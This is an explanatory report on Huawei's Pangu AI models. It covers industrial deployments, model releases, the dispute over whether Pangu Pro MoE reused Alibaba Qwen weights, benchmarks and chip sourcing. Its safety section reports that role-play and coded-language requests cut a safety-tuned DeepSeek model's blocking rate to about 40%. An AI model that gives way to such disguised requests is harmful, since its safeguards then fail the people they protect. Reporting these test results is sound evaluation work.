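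Customers use the language model mostly for office work. For example, Shenzhen's Futian district used a government model to build an assistant that matches residents' requests to public services. Huawei had trained that model on more than 200,000 government records.

### From a vision model to a railway inspection tool

Inspecting freight trains is one of Huawei's best-documented cases. Trackside cameras take about 80 pictures of each wagon as a train passes, or around 4,000 for a train of 50 wagons, according to *Huawei's TFDS solution*, a promotional article in Global Railway Review. Inspectors used to look through nearly all of them for cracks and loose or missing parts. Huawei says each inspector at one depot in Zhengzhou had to check about 15,000 pictures a day.

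Huawei started from a vision model with 3 billion parameters. Experienced staff at the depot supplied examples of faults they had collected over many years and showed Huawei's engineers how to classify them. The resulting tool first examines the large components in a picture and then looks for faults in smaller areas. It covers 67 types of wagon and more than 430 types of fault, 307 of them from the official maintenance rules.

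The tool filters out about 95% of the fault-free pictures, which leaves an inspector roughly 200 per train. When inspectors find a new kind of fault, they can label it and add it to the training data.

Huawei reports that the tool identifies 99.3% of faults, with fewer than four false alarms per train, and makes the work 200% more efficient than manual inspection. According to Huawei figures published in Railway Gazette International, checking a train used to take four or five people 15 minutes and now takes one or two people five to eight minutes. Staff time per train has therefore fallen from at least 60 minutes to at most 16, a saving of at least 73%.

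A saving of that size is plausible if people look at only a twentieth of the pictures. The 99.3% figure is harder to interpret, because Huawei gives neither the number of faults in the test nor the rate that human inspectors achieved before. Someone would have to recheck the pictures that the tool filters out to count the faults it misses, and Huawei doesn't describe such a check. The head of the depot's inspection workshop praises the system on Huawei's website, but neither trade magazine reports a test of its own. Because the tool analyses pictures, its results are not evidence about the language models.

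### Shandong Energy's coal mines

Shandong Energy, China's third-largest coal producer, was the first commercial customer for the mining model. Huawei, Shandong Energy and a partner, Yunding Technology, launched the model on 18 July 2023 with 21 applications (Huawei, 2023).

One application helps prevent rock bursts, in which rock under high pressure suddenly breaks apart. Miners drill holes to relieve the pressure, and specialists check that the drilling was done properly. In two mines, the vision model now analyses the drilling first. Huawei reports that this cut the specialists' workload by 82% and the time for a check from three days to 10 minutes. If both figures are right, most of the three days must have been waiting time.

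Huawei's *Shandong Energy Group Pioneers Intelligent Mining* also reports that the average work needed to deliver a model for a new task fell from 18 person-days to 12, compared with the mine operator's earlier system, which used a separately trained model for each task. This is the most direct test of the three-layer design, because the design's main purpose is to reduce the work needed for each additional model, and the one-third reduction is useful but modest.

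Other figures on the same page are less usable. Huawei writes that a model trained for one task can be applied to another "with a detection accuracy of over 23%", which would be very poor. The phrase may be a mistranslation of an improvement of 23%. Huawei and its partners, who jointly hold 30 patents, reported all the results, and there is no sign that anyone else has checked them.

### Pangu 5.0 and 5.5

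Pangu 5.0, announced on 21 June 2024, came in four size classes:

| Class | Parameters | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| E (embedded) | About 1 billion | Phones, tablets and PCs |
| P (professional) | About 10 billion | Quick, cheap responses |
| U (ultra) | 135 billion and 230 billion | Complex tasks |
| S (super) | About a trillion | Work that spans several fields |

It is unclear whether all of these models existed at the time. Wang told LatePost that when Huawei's device division asked for a small model in 2024, the smallest Pangu had 38 billion parameters, far too many for a phone. His account conflicts with Huawei's advertising in 2023, which included a 10-billion-parameter model. Three Huawei teams then spent three months producing a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which went into the Mate 70 phone later that year.

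Version 5.5 followed on 20 June 2025. Huawei Cloud (2025) announced changes to all five base models:

| Base model | Main change in version 5.5 |
|---|---|
| Language | A 718B model that answers easy questions quickly and reasons for longer about hard ones |
| Vision | A 30B mixture-of-experts model that also handles infrared, radar and laser scans |
| Multimodal | A "world model" that generates artificial driving scenes for training self-driving cars |
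| Prediction | One design for tables, sensor readings and inspection images |
| Scientific computing | Regional weather forecasts that combine several predictions |

Huawei also upgraded its 7-billion-parameter language model to handle long texts better and invent fewer facts, according to Developing Telecoms' *Huawei Cloud upgrades LLMs with Pangu Models 5.5* (2025). A research agent called DeepDiver uses that model to search the web and write reports. At the launch, Zhang said that Pangu ranked in the top group with models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and that this proved Ascend chips could train world-class models. The article does not name the rankings.

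The announcement included several results from customers of the prediction model. At the steelmaker Baowu, the model helps control the temperature of molten iron. Huawei says the temperature is now within the target range more than 90% of the time, but gives no earlier record for comparison. Baowu reportedly saves 2 kilograms of fuel per tonne of iron, or 20 tonnes a day for each blast furnace. A blast furnace typically uses around 500 kilograms of fuel per tonne, so the saving is about 0.4%. The saving would be worthwhile at Baowu's scale, but a change in the quality of the ore or coke could easily have the same effect.

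Tianjin Energy, a heating supplier, reportedly cut its energy use by 10% over one winter. Huawei does not say whether the figure is adjusted for the weather, and a mild winter would also reduce consumption. Huawei also provides no method or outside check for the result.

Huawei's totals for the use of Pangu are also weak evidence of how many customers use it, or how much. In July 2023 the company counted more than 10 industries and 400 "scenarios", according to Asia News Network's *Huawei unveils latest AI large language model* (2023). Huawei (2024) gave more than 30 industries but still 400 scenarios, and the 2025 announcement gave over 500 scenarios. Yet the launch announcement for version 3.0 had credited the mining model alone with over 1,000 "sub-scenarios", and the company doesn't define any of these terms.

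### Pangu-Weather

The best-tested model with the Pangu name is Pangu-Weather, which is not a language model. *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*, by Bi, Xie and colleagues, described it in *Nature* in July 2023. The model takes in the state of the atmosphere on a global grid, including temperature, wind and humidity at 13 levels, and predicts the same quantities some hours later.

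The team trained four versions, which forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. To forecast further, the model uses its own output as the next input. Errors build up with each step, so it uses the longest steps possible. A seven-day forecast needs seven 24-hour steps instead of 168 one-hour steps.

The team tested the model on weather from 2018, which it had left out of the training data. The model's error in five-day forecasts of a standard measure of air pressure patterns was about 11% lower than that of the main forecasting system at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF began running Pangu-Weather itself in 2023 and published the forecasts so that anyone could compare them with the actual weather.

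Huawei says the model is 10,000 times faster than conventional forecasting. The example in its Pangu 3.0 announcement is a 10-day typhoon forecast that used to take four to five hours on 3,000 servers and now takes 10 seconds on one. That is roughly 1,600 times faster, on far less hardware.

Pangu-Weather's results are not evidence that the Pangu language models are good, because it has a different design and learned from weather records. Its forecasts can also be scored against the weather that followed, while most answers from a language model can't be checked so simply. The results are not evidence of what Ascend chips can do either, because the team trained Pangu-Weather on Nvidia chips.

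### New leaders and other companies' models

By early 2025, Huawei was trying to maintain language models of many sizes, from 1 billion to 718 billion parameters, as well as multimodal models. Wang told LatePost that Huawei had promised some of them to customers, so the lab had to deliver them while chips were very scarce. Huawei employees often criticized Pangu on the company intranet. Wang opened the model to them for testing, promised weekly improvements and spent the evenings answering complaints.

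黄昱 writes that from 2023 other companies competed on the general ability of their models, on tools for developers and on building models into devices, while Pangu never became a product the public knew. Huawei had added Pangu to its HarmonyOS operating system in August 2023, but mainly as part of the voice assistant.

Huawei Cloud reorganized in 2025, but the effect on the Pangu teams is unclear. Shortly before the National Day holiday on 1 October, Huawei put Richard Yu in charge of Pangu. Yu had introduced the first Pangu models in 2021 while running Huawei Cloud, so 证券时报's *HarmonyOS 7来了！余承东重新负责盘古大模型* describes the appointment as a return. In June 2026 Yu said that Huawei had been a pioneer but, for various reasons, later "didn't do it well".

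Wang's departure became public on 28 March 2026, eight days after Wang attended, as project leader, the launch event for Pangu's open release, according to 羊城晚报's *华为人才离职创业公司估值1亿美元，曾获北大智能科学系博士学位* (2026). LatePost links the departure to a dispute over whether Huawei had copied another company's model. Wang's new company makes software that chooses among different developers' models for each step of a task.

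Huawei Cloud was also offering more models from other developers. Zhou Yuefeng, its new chief executive, said in March 2026 that the platform hosted more than 160 models and that Huawei would keep developing Pangu, according to GMT8 Press' *Huawei Cloud CEO Zhou Yuefeng* (2026). Zhou also promised more products for particular industries, so the older strategy continued.

Hosting competitors' models makes commercial sense for a company that sells computing power. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its pay-per-token service runs on its CloudMatrix 384 system, so a customer who uses DeepSeek there still pays for Huawei's hardware.

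### The withdrawal of openPangu 2.0

On 1 November 2026, Huawei Cloud announced that it would stop selling both hosted openPangu 2.0 models on 6 November and shut them down for existing customers on 30 November. It suggested replacing Flash with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and Pro with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Zhipu. It also said new openPangu versions were planned but gave no names or dates, according to IT之家's *华为云openPangu两款模型11月6日停售* (2026).

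Some media reported that Huawei Cloud would stop selling Pangu altogether. On 5 November, 证券时报 called this a misreading and said that openPangu-2.1-Pro would arrive on 15 November, according to 第一财经's *华为云即将于本月中旬更新上线盘古模型开源版本* (2026). 证券时报 did not name its source, but the new model appeared on that date, and the two older models shut down on 30 November as planned.

The claim that Huawei had dropped Pangu was therefore wrong but understandable. For nine days, new customers could buy neither the 2.0 models nor their successor, and the official notice directed users to competitors. The launch reports also mention no new version of Flash, so customers who wanted a small, cheap model still had reason to switch to DeepSeek.

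The new model reflects Huawei's own software needs more than those of mines or steelworks. Huawei used more than 100,000 specialized training examples to improve how the model chooses and uses tools, according to 快科技's *开源盘古新模型上线华为云* (2026). The model is meant to be better at operating HarmonyOS devices and at writing ArkTS, the programming language for HarmonyOS apps. It also writes operators, the small programs that carry out individual calculations on Ascend chips. Writing operators takes expert knowledge, so a model that does it well could make the chips easier to adopt. Huawei says throughput has risen substantially but gives no figure.

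Huawei Cloud's share of the Chinese market for hosted language models is unclear. The research company IDC puts Alibaba Cloud first with 46.6%, according to a 第一财经 headline from 29 October 2026, which leaves 53.4% for all other providers. Huawei Cloud's share would also include its customers' use of DeepSeek, GLM and other hosted models, so it would not show how much they use Pangu.

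## What outsiders have found

### The open release of June 2025

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE and of a dense 7-billion-parameter model, along with software for running such models on Ascend chips. The release let outsiders examine a large Pangu model of that generation for the first time.

The openPangu licence that Huawei used for its 2025 models is more restrictive than the Apache 2.0 licence of PanGu-α. It allows commercial use, but products must carry the words "Powered by openPangu". Nobody may download, run or modify the models within the European Union, so laboratories there can't test the weights without breaching the licence. Huawei doesn't explain the ban in the licence, but it probably wanted to avoid the EU rules for developers of general-purpose AI models, which took effect on 2 August 2025. Tencent also excludes the EU from its Hunyuan licences.

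### The fingerprint analysis

On 4 July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub alleging that Pangu Pro MoE came from Qwen2.5-14B, a dense model that Alibaba had released nine months earlier. The paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), lists six authors and no institution. According to zhangxinyue (2025), the author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. Anyone with both models' weights can repeat the central calculation, so the authors' identity matters little for checking it.

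Huawei allegedly upcycled another developer's model. In upcycling, a developer copies the feed-forward parts of a finished dense model to make the experts of a larger one, keeps the attention parts and continues training. Huawei had earlier built PanGu-Σ in much the same way from its own 13B PanGu-α.

HonestAGI compared the models in four steps:

1. Each layer has four attention matrices, called query, key, value and output. For each matrix, compute the standard deviation σ of all its numbers, which measures how widely they spread around their average.
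2. Arrange the values by layer. Both models have 48 layers, so each type of matrix gives a sequence σ₁, σ₂, …, σ₄₈.
3. Subtract the sequence's mean from each value and divide by the sequence's own standard deviation. This leaves the shape of the curve and removes its overall scale.
4. Correlate the curve from one model with the matching curve from the other. A result of 1 means that the two have exactly the same shape.

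Reordering the numbers in a matrix does not change their standard deviation, so the comparison still works if someone has reordered the model's internal channels. It uses attention matrices because upcycling changes the feed-forward parts more.

The correlations between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, averaging 0.927. Yoon and colleagues report that most pairs among the 12 models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They also found very similar curves in pairs with a known relationship, including one with Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller dense model.

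#### How unrelated models score

The figure of 0.927 is striking only if unrelated models score much lower. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) applied HonestAGI's measure to 27 pairs of models from different developers, not including Pangu. Fifteen pairs scored above 0.7, and five of those scored above 0.927. The highest score, 0.956, was for Meta's LLaMA-2-7B and DeepSeek's first 7B model, which have no common ancestor.

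A likely reason is that the curves contain less information than their length suggests. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, and networks of similar design can change with depth in similar ways, so two smooth curves may match by coincidence.

Chen and colleagues also tested 20 pairs in which one model was derived from the other, and all of them scored at least 0.997. Pangu's lower score doesn't rule out copying, because those derived models had received far less additional training than the 13 trillion tokens Huawei reports for Pangu. The 0.927 correlation justifies a closer look but cannot establish copying.

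*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) nevertheless repeats the range of 0.3 to 0.7 in its account of the dispute, although its tool combines four kinds of evidence and describes a match only as "statistically consistent" with descent. The combination produced no false matches among 107 difficult unrelated pairs on the paper's benchmark, which suggests that the problem is relying on one measure rather than comparing weights at all.

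#### Other objections and Huawei's reply

Critics pointed out that Qwen2.5-14B is a dense model, while Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture of experts. This is a weak objection, because upcycling turns a dense model into a mixture of experts.

The write-up by Yoon and colleagues is careless in places. It gives Pangu's training text as 13 trillion tokens in one passage and 15 trillion in another, and its reference list misspells the cryptographer Ian Miers's name as "Ian Mifer". It also asserts that core contributors to Pangu were probably aware of misconduct, which weight statistics cannot show. These faults are a reason to trust the authors less, but they don't change the correlations.

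Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation on 5 July. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and had important innovations in its architecture, according to Reuters (*Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The Decoder reported that the lab also said it had trained the model from scratch on Ascend hardware. HonestAGI's analysis had by then disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survived.

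The lab did acknowledge using other developers' open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Reusing code is common and is different from reusing weights. Code specifies a model's calculations, while weights come from expensive training. The architectural innovations don't settle whether the lab reused weights either, since a developer can add a new router to a model that started from someone else's weights.

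Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others modify the model and sell their versions if they keep the required notices. If Huawei started from Qwen, the main problems would be the missing acknowledgement and a false account of how it made its model.

### A retest with a different method

The strongest evidence is in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, an August 2025 paper by Zhang at Tsinghua University. It compares individual channels of the two models instead of one summary number per matrix.

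A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B both use 5,120 numbers, or channels, per token. Channels in separately trained models wouldn't be expected to correspond, because each model starts from its own random values. If one model's weights were derived from the other's, each channel should have a counterpart.

Zhang took the 101,486 tokens that the two vocabularies share and calculated the rotation that best turns one model's embeddings into the other's:

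Ũ = the rotation closest to E′ᵀE

Here E and E′ are the tables of embeddings for the shared tokens. For unrelated models, Ũ looks like random noise. For related ones, it has a single large entry in each row, which links a channel to its counterpart. Zhang then looked for the one-to-one matching of channels with the largest total t. A perfect match would give 5,120. The probability of reaching t by chance is at most about

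p ≈ n! × exp(−t²/2)

where n is the number of channels. The exponential is the approximate probability for one particular matching, and the factor n! allows for having picked the best of all possible matchings.

The total, t, for Pangu and Qwen was 3,862, which gives a p-value of about 10^(−3,222,373). Zhang warns that rounding errors could make the true p-value much larger, possibly by halving t, so the exponent should not be taken literally. But with 5,120 channels, the formula gives no evidence of a relationship until t exceeds about 280, so even half of 3,862 would be far too high to attribute to chance.

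Zhang's p-values for other pairs can be converted back into t and divided by the number of channels. This puts the Pangu result on a scale from 0 to 1 beside models whose history is known:

| Pair | Relationship | Share of a perfect match |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version | Fine-tuning | 1.00 |
| Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B | Disputed | 0.75 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | Long continued training | 0.71 |
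| Qwen1.5-1.8B and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | Upcycling | 0.63 |

On this measure Pangu Pro MoE is about as close to Qwen2.5-14B as Qwen2.5-7B is to its own predecessor.

As expected, the method found no link between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, or between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, a model of similar design from another company. To rule out shared training data as an explanation, Zhang trained four small models from two random starting points on two datasets. Models with the same starting point matched despite being trained on different data, but sharing only the data did not produce a match.

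Zhang found similar matches in the attention parts and the shared expert, and concluded that Pangu Pro MoE reuses weights from Qwen2.5-14B. The test cannot determine which model came first, so Zhang relied on the release dates, which leave little doubt. The analysis classifies the pair as a case of obfuscation, in which the channels match but apparently in a different order. Continued training would not reorder the channels, and it is not possible to determine from the weights who did so or why.

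Zhang's result is hard to reconcile with Huawei's denial, and it makes reuse of Qwen's weights very likely. It would still be worthwhile for a second group to repeat the test, which Zhang designed to run on an ordinary PC within an hour.

If Zhang is right, this would undermine only some of Huawei's technical claims. Huawei may still have trained the model on 13 trillion further tokens with Ascend chips, and the speeds reported in *Pangu Pro MoE* do not depend on where the parameters came from. But the model's benchmark scores would partly reflect Alibaba's training, so they would no longer show what Huawei can achieve from scratch. The result is also not direct evidence about Pangu Ultra or openPangu 2.0.

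### The anonymous letter

Within days of HonestAGI's post, a long letter in Chinese appeared on GitHub. Its anonymous author claimed to work on Pangu at Noah's Ark Lab and accused another team there of repeatedly presenting other companies' models as its own.

The letter alleged that this team had made an earlier 135B Pangu model by enlarging Qwen1.5-110B and training it further, and that the code still contained the name Qwen. It repeated the claim that Pangu Pro MoE came from Qwen2.5-14B, and said that the 718B model drew on DeepSeek-V3. The author described the later dense 135B model, Pangu Ultra, as honest work by a different team, which had trained it from scratch. The letter also complained of exhausting work, colleagues leaving and managers who ignored internal objections.

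Outsiders can check only some of this:

- Zhang's comparison supports the claim about Pangu Pro MoE. The letter is not independent support for HonestAGI, though, because its author could have read the earlier post.
- Outsiders can compare the published weights of the revised 718B model with those of DeepSeek-V3. The two have the same number of layers (61) and of routed experts per layer (256), but different widths. The resemblance is weak evidence, as DeepSeek had published its design and any competitor could adopt it.
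- Huawei has not released the earlier 135B model, and outsiders cannot test the claim about it without the weights.

Comparing weights can show that two models share an origin without relying on anyone's account, but it can't show who decided to reuse the weights or whether senior managers knew. An employee could know those things and could also describe unreleased models. But the letter is anonymous, and its author may be mistaken, hold a grudge against a rival team, or not be an employee at all. Its account of motives and internal politics therefore rests on the author's word, even if its technical claims turn out to be right.

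### Independent performance scores

Outside scores for Pangu language models are scarce. The most useful comes from SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmarking organization, which in September 2025 ranked the 718B model second among open models, behind DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. This ranking supports Huawei's claim that the model was in the same class as DeepSeek's, at least in Chinese.

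openPangu 2.0 and 2.1 are much harder to place. Neither mrexodia's tests of Flash nor, reportedly, Huawei's own report on 2.0 ranks the models against competitors.

Leading Chinese open models do have common outside scores. In August 2026 the software developer Willison (2026) noted results from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company:

| Model | Total parameters | Index score |
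|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 753B | 53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 1.7 trillion | 53 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27B | 52 |

A 27B model scored within a point of models up to 60 times its size, so openPangu-2.0-Pro's 505 billion parameters don't indicate where it would rank. Until someone runs it on the same tests, there is no independent evidence to support Yu's aim of making Pangu the best model in the world.

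### Safety testing and commitments

Huawei has published little about whether its Pangu models could help with dangerous activities. The main benchmark tables in its 2025 papers cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and following instructions, but not whether a model could assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or how easily a user can get around its safeguards. The small test of PanGu-Σ's conversations in 2023 did not cover these risks either. This gap matters more for openPangu 2.0 and 2.1 because Huawei designed them for agents.

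Huawei's most detailed public safety results are for another company's model. In September 2025 Huawei and Zhejiang University announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of DeepSeek R1 they had trained further on 1,000 Ascend chips. Huawei said it blocked nearly 100% of common harmful requests, including toxic speech, incitement to crime and "politically sensitive" content. The share blocked fell to about 40% when users disguised their requests through role-play or coded language.

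These figures can't be applied to Pangu, but they show that Huawei counts political censorship as part of safety and found in its own tests that the protection was easy to weaken. The sensitive-word filter on PanGu-α's training data also doesn't show how later Pangu models answer political questions.

In December 2024 Huawei was among 17 Chinese companies that signed voluntary safety commitments organized by China's AI Industry Alliance. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test their models for risks before release and be more open about them. Huawei did not join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that 16 companies, including Zhipu, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Those companies agreed to define the risks they consider intolerable and publish how they will avoid them.

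Outside assessors have paid more attention to Huawei's competitors. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, graded the safety practices of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, but not Huawei, in its December 2025 index.

### Who made the Ascend chips

Huawei presents Pangu as proof that a company can train large models without Nvidia, but PanGu-α and PanGu-Σ still relied on foreign technology. Huawei trained both on the original Ascend 910, a chip that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made until US restrictions ended its business with Huawei in September 2020.

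In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a die (the piece of silicon that does the computing) from TSMC in an Ascend 910B, a later chip that is supposed to be a Chinese product. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC also makes Ascend chips. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020, and it stopped deliveries to Sophgo, a Chinese customer whose order matched the chip. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

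The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for the 910B and that Huawei had obtained all of them. It attributed the figure to government officials. In 2025 TechInsights also found TSMC silicon in samples of the newer 910C, along with memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

Huawei has not said which factory made the chips in its Pangu training clusters. The largest run it has described used 8,192 chips, less than half a percent of the reported 2 million TSMC dies, so all of them could easily have come from TSMC, though SMIC could also have made them. Pangu is good evidence that Huawei can design chips and software to train large models, but weaker evidence that China can manufacture everything such training needs.
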